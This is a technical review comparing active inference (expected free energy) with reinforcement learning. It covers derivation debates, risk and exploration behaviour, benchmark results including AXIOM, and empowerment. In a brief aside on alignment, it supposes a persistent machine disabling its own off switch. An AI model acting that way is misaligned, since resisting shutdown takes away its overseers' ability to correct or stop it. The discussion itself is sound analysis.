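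An ordinary POMDP reward is linear in the belief, which makes the value of acting optimally convex, so an agent never loses on average by learning more before it acts. The same is true with the negative entropy reward. But Wei shows that information gain is concave in the belief, so an agent that maximises it may be worse off, by its own score, for having learned something early.

### Is the agent more cautious?

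Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, argue that expected free energy also makes an agent averse to risk. Their test uses a T-shaped maze like that of the simulated rats, but one upper arm pays $1,000 per move, the other costs $1,000 per move, and the cue at the bottom is perfectly reliable. The agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. They report the following behaviour:

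| Objective | First move | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | The cue | $1,000 for certain |
| Expected reward plus information gain | The cue or an upper arm, at random | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, equally likely |
| Expected reward | Any location, at random | As above if it leaves the middle; otherwise $1,000 or −$1,000 (a quarter each) or $0 (half) |

The third agent does badly because it considers only the immediate payoff of its first move, which averages zero everywhere. A reward maximiser that planned both moves would never stay in the middle, because leaving is worth $1,000 on average and staying is worth nothing. The gap between the last two rows therefore comes from planning only one move ahead.

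The difference between the first two rows is harder to explain. They have the same average payoff, yet the active inference agent avoids the gamble. The log preferences in the simulation put the prize and the loss equally far from neutral, so the average log preference is the same at the cue as in an upper arm. Both locations also reveal the full layout. The two moves therefore have the same expected free energy, whether the preferences concern states or observations, so the formula does not favour the cue.

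To avoid this gamble, an agent must place the loss further below neutral than the prize is above it. The agent with two doors did this, since in log terms its shock was 2.56 below a neutral observation and its prize was 1.53 above. A reward can be asymmetric in the same way. The entropy term can make an agent less cautious, as it did with the glasses.

Da Costa and colleagues concede that a retuned reward reproduces the behaviour. If the designer charges $1 for staying in the middle, the reward maximiser leaves. If the designer also raises the loss from $1,000 to $1,001, the reward maximiser goes to the cue first, as the active inference agent does. They object that nobody can say whether the loss should be $1,001 or $1,005, and that in a complex environment the choice may have unexpected effects. They would rather keep the true payoff and build the attitudes to information and risk into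 the objective.

This is a reasonable argument for an information term, which saves the designer from guessing where an agent should explore. It is less persuasive for risk, because whoever writes the preferences still has to decide how bad the loss is.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way of treating decisions as inference, called *control as inference*. The designer adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each time step, recording whether that step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward, which must be zero or negative so that exp(r) is at most 1. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it must have taken.

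*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) puts the two frameworks in the same notation. Active inference encodes the goal as a prior over observations, and the resulting score includes information gain. Control as inference leaves the model of the world accurate and conditions on success. With a uniform prior over actions, its objective is expected reward plus a bonus for random actions, minus a penalty for ambiguous observations. It therefore explores by acting randomly, while an active inference agent chooses actions that it expects to be informative.

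Conditioning on success can also distort the agent's beliefs. Suppose the two-door agent opens a door without knowing what is behind it, with its log preferences as rewards. The probability of "optimal" is 0.60 for the prize and 0.01 for the shock. An agent that assumes success assigns probability 0.60/0.61 = 0.98 to the prize being behind whichever door it opens. It values the gamble at ln(0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.01) = −1.19, compared with −2.04 for waiting, even though the gamble's true expected reward is −2.56. According to Millidge and colleagues, the usual remedy is to hold the agent's beliefs about how the world behaves fixed, so that assuming success changes only its choice of actions.

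Each framework can also be derived from the other under certain conditions. *Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control with partial observations. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a close relative of control as inference, from expected free energy by using exponentiated rewards as preferences and letting the information term vanish.

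Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning usually favours random actions, whereas expected free energy favours varied states, a difference that the word "entropy" can conceal. A robot that stands in one room pressing buttons at random has very random actions but little variety in its states. In fully observed problems, active inference is closer to *state-marginal matching*, in which the agent tries to visit states with given frequencies. Millidge and colleagues equate the two.

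### What is new about the objective

Compared with a fixed reward on states or outcomes, expected free energy adds credit for a spread of outcomes and for information the agent may never use. Broader forms of reinforcement learning can include both. Convex MDPs cover the first and rewards on beliefs cover the second, so an engineer could build the same score without mentioning free energy. The particular combination is a better candidate for novelty because it fixes the weight of a nat of information relative to a nat of preference, though that weight still depends on how sharply the designer specifies the preferences.

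With expected free energy, the designer still has to specify the goal. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) argues that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". It adds that larger applications of active inference often take the reward from a reinforcement learning environment and give it to the agent as an observation to prefer. A designer who left the cat out of the dish robot's reward could just as easily leave it out of the preferences.

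Da Costa and colleagues would reply that an engineer who adds an information bonus to a reward is making an ad hoc choice, whereas in active inference the whole score follows from assumptions about how biological agents interact with the world. They also say that any reinforcement learning agent satisfying those assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. Because the framework is so general, it is useful for comparing agents, but the label "active inference" is little help in predicting what an agent will do until someone specifies its preferences.

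## Where does the formula for expected free energy come from?

Da Costa and colleagues' claim that the score follows from assumptions about living things depends on the *free energy principle*, Friston's theory that active inference grew out of. According to the principle, anything that keeps itself in existence, from a bacterium to a person, behaves as if it were minimising the surprise of what it senses, by minimising variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise. Whether expected free energy follows from the principle determines whether curiosity is part of being an agent or something someone chose to add.

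### The original argument and the gap in it

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) reconstructs the usual justification as a proof by contradiction. An organism that obeys the free energy principle minimises free energy in everything it does, including how it selects plans. If it expected to follow plans that would raise its free energy later, it would select those plans, and so would not be minimising free energy. It must therefore expect to choose the plans that minimise its future free energy.

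This argument needs a formula for the free energy of a plan, and it doesn't supply one. Friston and others took the formula to be G. Millidge and colleagues propose two tests for any candidate. It should compare the agent's updated belief with its model, as variational free energy does, and it should never be less than the expected surprise. They keep the terms of variational free energy, make them depend on the plan, and average over predicted observations. They call the result the *free energy of the future*, or FEF. With C(o,s) for the joint preference model, the two formulas are:

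FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln C(o,s)]

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln C(o,s)]

FEF contains the belief the agent will hold after the observation, while G contains the belief it holds before. G therefore equals FEF minus the expected information gain. On this account, the curiosity in G comes from how its inventors defined it, not from variational inference.

Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future (FEF) discourages exploration. Like variational free energy, FEF splits into an accuracy term and a complexity term. The complexity term measures how far the agent expects an observation to move its beliefs, which is the expected information gain. Penalising this movement stops an agent from reading too much into an observation it has already received, but when the agent is choosing what to observe, the same penalty makes it prefer observations from which it expects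 to learn little.

That result depends on how one builds the preference model. For FEF, Millidge and colleagues multiply the preferred observations in each state by the agent's predicted states, q(s|π). For G, they multiply C(o) by the updated belief, q(s|o,π). If one uses G's version for both, the updated belief cancels out of FEF and leaves only the expected cost, −E[ln C(o)], which neither rewards nor penalises information gain. If one uses FEF's version for both, with the same preferences in every state, FEF is the expected cost plus the information gain, and G is the expected cost alone. "Discourages" is therefore too strong as a general statement. But FEF doesn't reward learning for its own sake in either case, so an agent that minimises free energy into the future need not be curious.

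G also fails the test about surprise. The expected cost is the expected surprise under the agent's preferences, and FEF is never below it. With accurate inference, G equals the expected cost minus the information gain, so an agent can lower its G while raising its expected surprise. The two-door agent did this when it preferred to open a door blind rather than wait.

Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows engineers should stop using G. They leave open which objective, if any, the free energy principle requires, and note that Friston first formulated the principle in continuous time, where a derivation may still exist.

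### Evidence and divergence

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) traces the information term to a different source. It distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal expressed as a probability distribution. With an *evidence objective*, such as reward maximisation, the agent maximises E[ln C(o)], the average log preference of what it will observe. With a *divergence objective*, such as that of the robot that dropped one tray in five, the agent minimises KL[q(o|π) ‖ C(o)], which is the risk term in G.

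In a small simulation, Millidge and colleagues used a preference distribution with two peaks. Optimising the evidence objective produced a narrow spike at the higher peak, while optimising the divergence objective reproduced both peaks. They suggest that the divergence objective might explain *probability matching*, in which people offered a bet with a 90% chance of winning and one with a 10% chance choose the worse bet about a tenth of the time. The explanation works only if people's preferences happen to match those odds.

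The divergence is the expected cost minus the entropy of the predicted observations, so minimising it favours varied observations. This entropy is the sum of the information gain and the ambiguity. When observations vary because they reflect a fact the agent doesn't know, the divergence favours them for the information they provide. The evidence objective has no entropy term, so it doesn't favour observations for being varied or informative.

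Observations can also vary because they are noisy, and the entropy lowers the divergence as much for noise as for information. Suppose the two-door agent can also read a broken cue that points left or right at random. The divergence is 1.347 for both this cue and the cue that is correct 90% of the time, because in both cases the agent expects "left" and "right" equally often. G is the divergence plus the ambiguity, and adding the ambiguity cancels the reduction that comes from noise.

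This relation gives G some theoretical support. Ambiguity is never negative when observations are discrete, so an agent that minimises G is minimising an upper bound on the divergence. Millidge and colleagues write that G is an upper bound only when the information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. Their equation implies that the entropy must instead be at least as large as the information gain, which is always true for discrete observations.

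### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley had already proposed a divergence objective as a replacement for G in 2020, the *free energy of the expected future*, or FEEF. It compares the whole predicted future, hidden states included, with the preferred one:

FEEF(π) = KL[q(o,s|π) ‖ C(o,s)]

With the preference model that G uses, this reduces to the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, so FEEF is G without the ambiguity term but with the information gain. Its main attraction is that it becomes variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent can perceive and plan with one objective, whereas an agent that plans with G needs two. Millidge and colleagues say one could argue from this that the free energy principle mandates FEEF. The argument assumes that preferences don't apply to the present, because an agent can't usefully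 want its current observation to be different.

The table gives the scores, in nats, for the two-door agent's opening moves, where lower is better. The FEF row uses Millidge and colleagues' preference model for FEF, with the same preferences in every state.

| Objective | Open a door blind | Read the 90% cue | Read the broken cue | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.558 | 2.040 | 2.040 | 2.040 |
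| FEF | 3.251 | 2.408 | 2.040 | 2.040 |
| G | 1.865 | 1.672 | 2.040 | 2.040 |
| FEEF | 1.865 | 1.347 | 1.347 | 2.040 |

Only the agent that minimises G chooses the working cue. An agent that minimises FEF prefers to wait, and one that minimises FEEF is equally willing to read the broken cue. The FEEF agent would choose the working cue if it planned two moves ahead, because reading that cue lowers the score of the next move. Millidge and colleagues describe the credit for noise as an additional exploratory term, but that description is generous, because an agent with such a term could choose to watch static. On this small problem, G produces better behaviour than the objective with the tidier derivation, even though G's own derivation is in doubt.

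### Deriving the score from physics

In 2023, Friston, Da Costa and others offered a different foundation, which *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* summarises. They start from the statistical physics of systems that move partly at random, and ask when the probabilities of a system's possible paths lead to expected free energy. Their key condition is that the system is "conservative", meaning that random fluctuations are vanishingly small and sensing is almost free of uncertainty. In a discrete model, this requires each state to produce its own observation with certainty. The competing versions of G then agree, and the ambiguity is zero.

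This condition rules out a cue that is wrong 10% of the time, along with most of the problems for which anyone would want G. Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term in applications because it drives an agent towards situations where its observations are unambiguous, so that it behaves like a conservative system. That may be a sensible reason to add the term, but it doesn't derive it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley had a related complaint about an earlier argument from physics. That argument obtains G as a special case of the Gibbs free energy, and one then has to explain why an agent should minimise the Gibbs free energy.

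In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Théophile Champion and colleagues ask whether a single definition can yield all the versions of G in the literature. If G is defined as risk over observations plus ambiguity, the version with an explicit information gain is exactly equal to it, and the two versions that use preferences over states are upper bounds on it. But Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for this definition. They do find one for risk over *states* plus ambiguity, which starts from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states at some future time. However, the version with the explicit information gain, the term that represents curiosity, can't be recovered from that definition, so it still lacks a derivation.

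Requiring the versions to be consistent also restricts which goals a designer can state. Suppose a sensor reports whether the dishes are clean and is right 60% of the time, and the designer wants it to read "clean" 80% of the time. Even if the dishes were always clean, it would read "clean" only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preference over the state of the dishes gives impossible probabilities of 2 for clean and −1 for dirty. Working agents avoid this by using preferences over either observations or states, without translating between them.

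### Adding priors until the formula appears

Bert de Vries and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology took a different approach in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, released in 2025 and revised with added experiments in 2026. They objected that existing methods used a tree search or a separate objective for planning. If the free energy principle is right, planning should result from the same minimisation of variational free energy that governs perception.

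To achieve this, they multiply the generative model by a preference distribution over states and by three *epistemic priors*. With θ for the model's parameters, the priors are:

- for plans, proportional to exp(H[q(s|π)]), which favours plans that lead to varied states;
- for states, proportional to exp(−E[H(o|s,θ)]), which favours states with unambiguous observations;
- for pairs of observations and states, proportional to exp(KL[q(θ|o,s) ‖ q(θ|s)]), which favours pairs that teach the agent about its model.

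Minimising the ordinary variational free energy of this enlarged model is then the same as minimising

E[G(π)] + complexity,

up to a constant. The complexity is the KL divergence from the generative model to the agent's final beliefs about plans and futures, so it holds those beliefs close to what the model predicts.

The proof works because variational free energy contains minus the logarithm of each prior, and the logarithm undoes the exponential. For example, if one plan leads to one state for certain and another leads to either of two states with equal probability, their entropies are 0 and ln 2. The prior therefore makes the second plan twice as probable as the first, before accounting for the agent's preferences. This lowers the second plan's free energy by ln 2 relative to the first, the same amount by which the entropy term would lower G.

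Choosing priors to obtain the formula does not by itself justify it. The 2026 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* states that the priors are there to make the free energy decompose in this way. The same method would produce any score. If a designer gives each plan a prior proportional to exp(−K), where K is the number of left turns in the plan, variational inference will minimise left turns plus complexity. Reversing the sign in the third prior gives an agent that avoids learning about its model.

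The priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the result of inference, whereas a prior normally expresses what an agent believes before inference. The agent therefore has to find beliefs that minimise a free energy defined by those same beliefs. De Vries and colleagues report that standard optimisation converged in all their test environments, which answers the practical worry about whether the agent can find such beliefs.

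The theorem does establish that G is compatible with variational inference, so a designer who wants G can use general-purpose inference methods to get it. One could also defend the priors directly, for example by arguing that an agent that keeps its future states varied will adapt better. That argument would be about which agents do well, and its success wouldn't depend on the free energy principle.

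### Is the principle itself any use?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes the broader complaint in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. He argues that anything derived from it can also be derived from its premises, so researchers lose nothing by ignoring it. He also finds it easier to think about feedback controllers, such as thermostats, and reinforcement learning systems in those terms than as active inference.

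Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the principle. He compares it with the principle of stationary action in physics, and says that one can test whether a particular system conforms to it. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) defended the mathematics against a critique by Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley based on linear systems. They accepted the critique's results as accurate, but argued that the critics had misinterpreted how surprise and variational free energy relate, and that the results do not refute the principle. Their reply defends the principle's correctness, whereas Byrnes doubts its usefulness.

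The comparison with stationary action is only partly convincing, though a tautology can be useful. Physicists get definite equations of motion from stationary action once they specify a system, while researchers who accept the free energy principle still have to choose between FEF, G and FEEF, which lead to different moves in a problem with two doors. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley see this as an advantage because it leaves active inference researchers free to try other objectives. But the more objectives the principle permits, the less it supports any one of them. Byrnes may still be wrong that the principle adds nothing for AI, because a redundant theory can lead engineers to good designs, and only experiments can show whether it has.

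### What an alignment argument loses

If every agent that persists had to minimise G, an alignment researcher could predict that an advanced AI would seek information and avoid ambiguous situations, however its developers had trained it. If G is a design choice, the prediction applies only to systems whose developers included the terms that produce this behaviour, and only until further training removes them or a developer takes them out because exploration uses too many resources.

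Without a law guaranteeing that people minimise expected free energy (G), it is also harder to argue that people and machines share an objective. The claim that people minimise G is then one hypothesis about how they choose, to be tested against their behaviour like any other. If it is correct, a machine that also minimises G might understand its human partner more easily.

The fixed weighting of information relative to preference, which is the objective's best claim to novelty, also loses its justification. An engineer whose agent opens doors just to see what is behind them can now reduce the information bonus without violating any principle, but then has to justify the new weight.

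The loss is smaller than it looks, because results about what an agent does when it minimises G hold wherever the formula came from. A law that covered everything that persists would also cover dangerous systems, since a machine that disables its own off switch is, if anything, better at persisting than one that lets its owner use it.

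## How well do active inference agents perform against reinforcement learning?

An active inference agent that scores every plan separately must score A^T plans to look T steps ahead with A possible actions. With 4 actions, that means 256 plans over 4 steps and 1,048,576 over 10. The number soon becomes too large, so researchers have to take shortcuts to test active inference on anything larger than a small maze, and most of these limit what the agent can do.

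### Ways round the cost of planning

A designer can avoid comparing plans by training a neural network to choose an action directly from the situation, as most reinforcement learning systems do, with expected free energy as the training signal. Training such a *learned policy* takes a lot of computation, but choosing an action then takes a single pass through the network. A place becomes less informative once the agent has visited it, so the signal shifts during training, which complicates learning.

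An agent can also score only a sample of plans. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of plans at random, keeps the best, and draws the next batch from plans similar to those. It may never find a good plan that is unlike any in the early batches. Tree search, as in sophisticated inference, saves computation by dropping improbable branches, so it ignores any dangers on them.

*Factorisation over time* shrinks the tables that the agent has to fill in. Suppose it can be in 5 places and take 4 actions. A table with an entry for every 4-step sequence of actions and places has (5 × 4)⁴ = 160,000 entries. A separate table for each step, linking one place and action to the next place, has 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 entries, or 400 for all four steps. The total number of entries then grows in proportion to the number of steps. The drawback is that the agent's planned actions can depend on where it will be,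 but not on what it will have seen on the way there.

*Contrastive* methods reduce the computation needed for each score. A model of camera images normally has to predict every pixel, but a contrastive model only has to pick out which of several images matches a given hidden state, so it can ignore details that don't help with the matching.

### Early tests on standard tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) tested an agent that planned with the cross-entropy method on four reinforcement learning tasks. The agent minimised the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) rather than the expected free energy, G, and it preferred high values of each task's reward. It saw the full state, so it could seek information only about its own model of how actions change the world.

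The clearest result came from Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets a reward only at the top. The agent performed optimally from the first of 25 episodes, each lasting at most 200 steps. A version without the information term failed on average, as did one that sought out transitions its model predicted with high variance. In Cup Catch, which also rewards only success, all three did equally well after about 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random actions are enough to find the goal there. In a maze with no reward, the agent covered more ground in 35 episodes than one that moved at random, though random movement is a weak baseline.

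They also compared the active inference agent with soft actor-critic (SAC) on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. SAC is a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their effects. After 100 episodes the active inference agent was well ahead at both running and flipping. But the two agents differed in whether they learned a predictive model as well as in their objective, and SAC was the only baseline on this task. Agents that learn such a model usually need less experience, whatever they maximise, so the lead may not be due to the objective.

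*Contrastive Active Inference* (2021) addressed tasks with camera images. Its contrastive agent clearly outperformed active inference agents that model whole images, used less computation, and coped better with distracting objects in the scene. It closely matched reinforcement learning agents that had hand-designed rewards. It did not use such a reward, although someone still had to supply the preferred outcome.

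### Ten games in 10,000 steps

In the most ambitious recent test, Heins and colleagues (2025) at the company VERSES built AXIOM, an agent that learns simple video games from pixels without neural networks. AXIOM groups the pixels of each frame into objects, assigns each object a type, and describes its motion as a series of simple patterns such as falling or bouncing. Another part of the model uses the agent's action and the nearest object to predict the next pattern and the reward. When nothing in the model explains a new event, AXIOM adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant components.

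To choose an action, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 futures and scores them by expected reward plus expected information gain about its model. (The published formula gives the information gain the opposite sign, but it is a bonus in the text and results.) The game supplies the reward, so AXIOM's goal has the same source as a reinforcement learner's.

The two baselines were BBF, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns quickly without a predictive model, and DreamerV3, which learns one. Each agent played ten games, with ten runs of 10,000 steps per game. The table gives the average total reward, where higher is better.

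| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

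In the figures reported by Heins and colleagues, AXIOM beat both baselines in six games, matched the better one in two, and did worse than both in Cross and Drive. Its leads in Gold and Hunt were very large. The figures contradict the paper's claim that AXIOM did as well as or better than both baselines in every game.

As the second column shows, removing the information gain raised the average in eight of the ten games. The resulting agent, which plans for reward alone, beat both baselines in nine. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, though not in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues explain that the information bonus draws the agent to states that are informative but reduce its reward. Total reward over a short run also counts every mistake made while learning, so exploration might increase the total in a longer run. But on this benchmark, active inference's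 advantage over reinforcement learning doesn't come from information gain, the part of its objective that distinguishes it from reward maximisation.

Most of AXIOM's performance seems to come from its world model. When Heins and colleagues stopped AXIOM from merging components, its score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Merging lets the agent generalise from single events. After losing points when a ball hits the floor in a few places, it expects to lose them anywhere along the floor. A version given additional knowledge, in the form of a hand-tuned distance at which objects interact, scored higher than standard AXIOM in nine games.

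The games also suit AXIOM. Heins and colleagues designed them around single-coloured objects that move smoothly and rarely interact, which matches AXIOM's built-in assumptions, while the baselines have to learn these regularities from scratch. Where a baseline looked no better than random after 10,000 steps, Heins and colleagues checked that it improved with more training, so the result is about how quickly each method learns, not how well it can eventually perform.

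AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF, but also spends 252 to 534 milliseconds per step planning. On one graphics processor, 10,000 steps take AXIOM 45 to 92 minutes, BBF about 23 minutes and DreamerV3 nearly 3 hours. AXIOM needs less experience than BBF in most games but more computing time.

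A person can read AXIOM's model directly, for example by plotting where on the screen the agent expects to lose points. The scores don't measure this benefit, which would help anyone checking what an agent has learned. But it comes from the model's structure, so a reward maximiser with the same model would be just as readable.

### When seeking information helps

Experiments from 2026 isolate the effect of the information terms more cleanly because they keep the rest of the agent fixed. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries and colleagues gave several planners the same correct model of each environment. One planner minimised the paper's full objective, while another dropped the information terms and, in effect, maximised expected reward.

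In a T-shaped maze with a perfectly reliable cue, the planner with information terms always visited the cue and found the reward. The planner without them never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time. In a version of the Reactivity Maze, the planner with information terms succeeded every time, compared with 94% for sophisticated inference and 61% for standard planning over fixed sequences. Standard planning visited the cue in only 66% of episodes because it can't account for the agent's ability to react to what the cue reveals.

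The third environment, DoorKey, is closer to an ordinary benchmark. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 6 × 6 grid, while seeing only the 3 × 3 patch around it. Existing active inference software couldn't run on DoorKey, because that software lists every state and observation. With factorisation over time, the planner could look 20 steps ahead, and it succeeded in 89% of episodes. The planner without information terms also succeeded in 89%, and took fewer steps on average (27 against 31). The agent comes across the key and the door while moving around, so it doesn't need a separate incentive to look for them.

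These agents had the correct model from the start. Benedikt Waldeck's *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (October 2026) tested agents that had to learn part of the model. In one grid, the agent doesn't know how its observations relate to its location, and a short route runs through fog that makes different places look alike. In the other, the agent doesn't know where some moves lead. It can take a route that works half the time or learn to use a detour that always works.

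| Task | Success with information terms | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze | 100% | 52% |
| Reactivity Maze | 100% | 17% |
| DoorKey | 89% | 89% |
| Fog maze, learning what observations mean | 96% | 81% |
| Detour, learning where moves lead | 100% | 49% |

Waldeck also removed the terms one at a time. In the fog maze, an agent that kept the penalty for ambiguous observations but lost the bonus for learning about its model never reached the goal in 500 episodes. Everything it hadn't visited looked ambiguous, so it stayed near the start and bumped into the wall. It did much worse than an agent with neither term, so adjusting G one term at a time can badly hurt performance.

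These gaps come from short-sighted planning, which a reward maximiser can avoid. The reward-based planners in the T-maze and the Reactivity Maze saw no value in visiting the cue because their plans couldn't depend on what they would learn there. A reward maximiser that planned over its future beliefs, like the dish robot that checked the light, would have gone to the cue. In Waldeck's detour task, the reward-based planner treated each episode separately, so it gave no weight to what it could learn now and use in the next 299. The information bonus makes up for short-sighted planning, as Wei's analysis predicts. This is useful because planning over beliefs often takes too much computation, but active inference can also take a lot. In DoorKey, the planner runs 3,000 optimisation steps before every move, or roughly 90,000 per episode.

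According to Waldeck, the advantage requires that the agent can survive its exploration, that the unknown area is small enough for its curiosity to run out, and that knowing the model changes which route is best. A household robot would often fail the first condition, because it can't drop glasses to learn how fragile they are.

### Preferences that give the route away

An active inference agent's performance also depends on how its designer specifies its preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) tests this in a 3 × 3 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. The agent knows where it is but not what its moves do. It plans four moves, which gives 256 possible plans, and 6 of them reach the goal.

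Filippo Torresan and colleagues varied two features of the agents' preferences. A *hard* goal puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* goal spreads it, with more on squares closer to the target. With *goal shaping*, the agent gets a separate preference for each time step, and together these preferences mark out a path. They trained ten agents for each of the four combinations, for 200 episodes.

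With goal shaping and hard goals, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With goal shaping and soft goals, they learned more slowly and still failed occasionally late in the experiment. Without shaping, performance collapsed around episode 50 and then recovered, and in most later episodes at least six of the ten agents succeeded. Soft goals did slightly better than hard ones without shaping.

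The shaped agents, whose designer had already worked out a solution for them, performed best but learned the least about the grid. Unshaped agents eventually found all six routes, which might help them if one became blocked, though Torresan and colleagues did not test this.

Several kinds of agent succeeded despite ranking some failing plans above successful ones. They added up the probabilities of all plans that shared a next action, and the six successful plans together often outweighed the failing ones. An agent that followed its top-ranked plan would have failed more often, so reporting only the preferences and the score leaves out part of the explanation. The study has no reinforcement learning baseline, but it shows that two active inference agents with the same destination can perform very differently, so the choice of preferences could confound any comparison between frameworks.

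### The same bonus in an ordinary reinforcement learner

If the bonus for information is what helps, a reinforcement learning agent should benefit from it as well. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, tested this by adding information gain to existing algorithms, including SAC. Their agent keeps its reward and maximises

expected future reward + α₁ × randomness of actions + α₂ × information gain,

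where α₁ and α₂ are weights. To estimate the information gain, they train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and measure how far the predictions disagree. Each predicted quantity contributes ln(1 + d/n), where d is the variance between the networks and n is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the contribution is 0.69 nats. Once experience has reduced the disagreement to a tenth of the noise, it is about 0.10.

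Sukhija and colleagues compared the resulting agents with their unmodified versions and with other ways of encouraging exploration, using five runs per task. The version built on SAC matched or beat the alternatives on every standard control task they report. The difference was largest when they added a small penalty for forceful movements. An agent that explores at random tends to do nothing under such a penalty, and plain SAC struggled, especially at balancing a pole and walking. The bonus slightly delayed learning on a task that required a simulated humanoid only to stand still, which takes little exploration.

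They also made a simulated humanoid stand, walk and run from camera images, and believed their scores were the highest published for algorithms that don't plan with a predictive model. Replacing information gain with a different measure of novelty still improved on SAC, but by less. Training the prediction networks takes additional computation.

The weight on the bonus mattered as much as the bonus itself. Sukhija and colleagues can derive their objective by minimising the KL divergence between the futures the agent predicts and a target that favours high reward, much as active inference researchers derive theirs. This derivation gives information gain and random actions the same weight. In practice the two quantities differ in size, so they gave each its own weight and automatically adjusted α₂, the weight on information gain, so that the agent would seek at least as much information as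 a slowly updated copy of itself. Two other methods that added a bonus to SAC, one with a fixed weight and one with a different automatic rule, did poorly on the tasks with movement costs. This counts against the idea that a principled formula can settle how much an agent should value information.

None of the baselines was an active inference agent, so the study doesn't rank the two frameworks. It does show that an agent can benefit from directed exploration while keeping reward in its objective. To settle which framework performs better, an experiment would need to give two agents the same world model and planner and change only the objective. The comparison of AXIOM with and without its information gain term comes closest, and the version without it usually did better.

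### How far the results reach

Active inference has so far worked well in small environments. The planning experiments of 2026 use mazes and grids, and Waldeck's detour has 20 squares. AXIOM handles images of 210 × 160 pixels, but its games are deliberately plain. Heins and colleagues say they have not tested it on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning. They name Atari games and Minecraft as targets for a future version, which would have to find its own assumptions about objects instead of relying on built-in ones.

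None of these experiments includes a language-model agent, so they don't show how active inference would compare with a system like GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would also be hard to design, because AXIOM begins each game knowing only a few general facts about objects, while a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, probably including descriptions of similar games. The comparison would favour the language model if it counted only the 10,000 steps of play, and AXIOM if it counted all the data each system had ever seen.

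## What does an agent do when it maximises mutual information?

The information gain in expected free energy is the mutual information between hidden states and observations, and an agent that maximises it looks for things it doesn't yet know. Other pairs of variables produce very different agents, so an instruction to maximise mutual information has to name the two variables. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) add two more choices in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*: whether the variable belongs to the agent or to someone else, and whether the agent should raise or lower the information. Lowering it suits, for example, a robot that has to hide its goal from an opponent.

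Most of the research concerns agents that increase mutual information involving their own variables. It uses three pairs of variables: the agent's actions and future states, a label the agent chooses and the states it leads to, and the agent's internal representations and its inputs.

### Actions and future states

Empowerment (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) is the largest mutual information an agent can achieve between its actions and its later sensor readings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

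With a for the action and s′ for the later sensor reading, the definition is

empowerment = max over p(a) of H(s′) − H(s′|a).

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the two entropies as variety and controllability. The agent needs many possible outcomes, and its choice has to determine which one occurs. If each action has only one possible outcome, H(s′|a) is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. A robot at a junction that can reliably reach any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Adding a second route to each room doesn't increase this. A robot in a lift that stops at one of eight floors at random, whichever button it presses, has 0 bits.

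Noise lowers the mutual information between action and outcome. Suppose the agent with two doors has read the cue and is 90% sure where the prize is. It can then choose between prize and shock with a 10% error rate. If it uses both doors equally often, the outcome has 1 bit of entropy, of which −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits remain once the action is known. The mutual information is therefore 0.531 bits.

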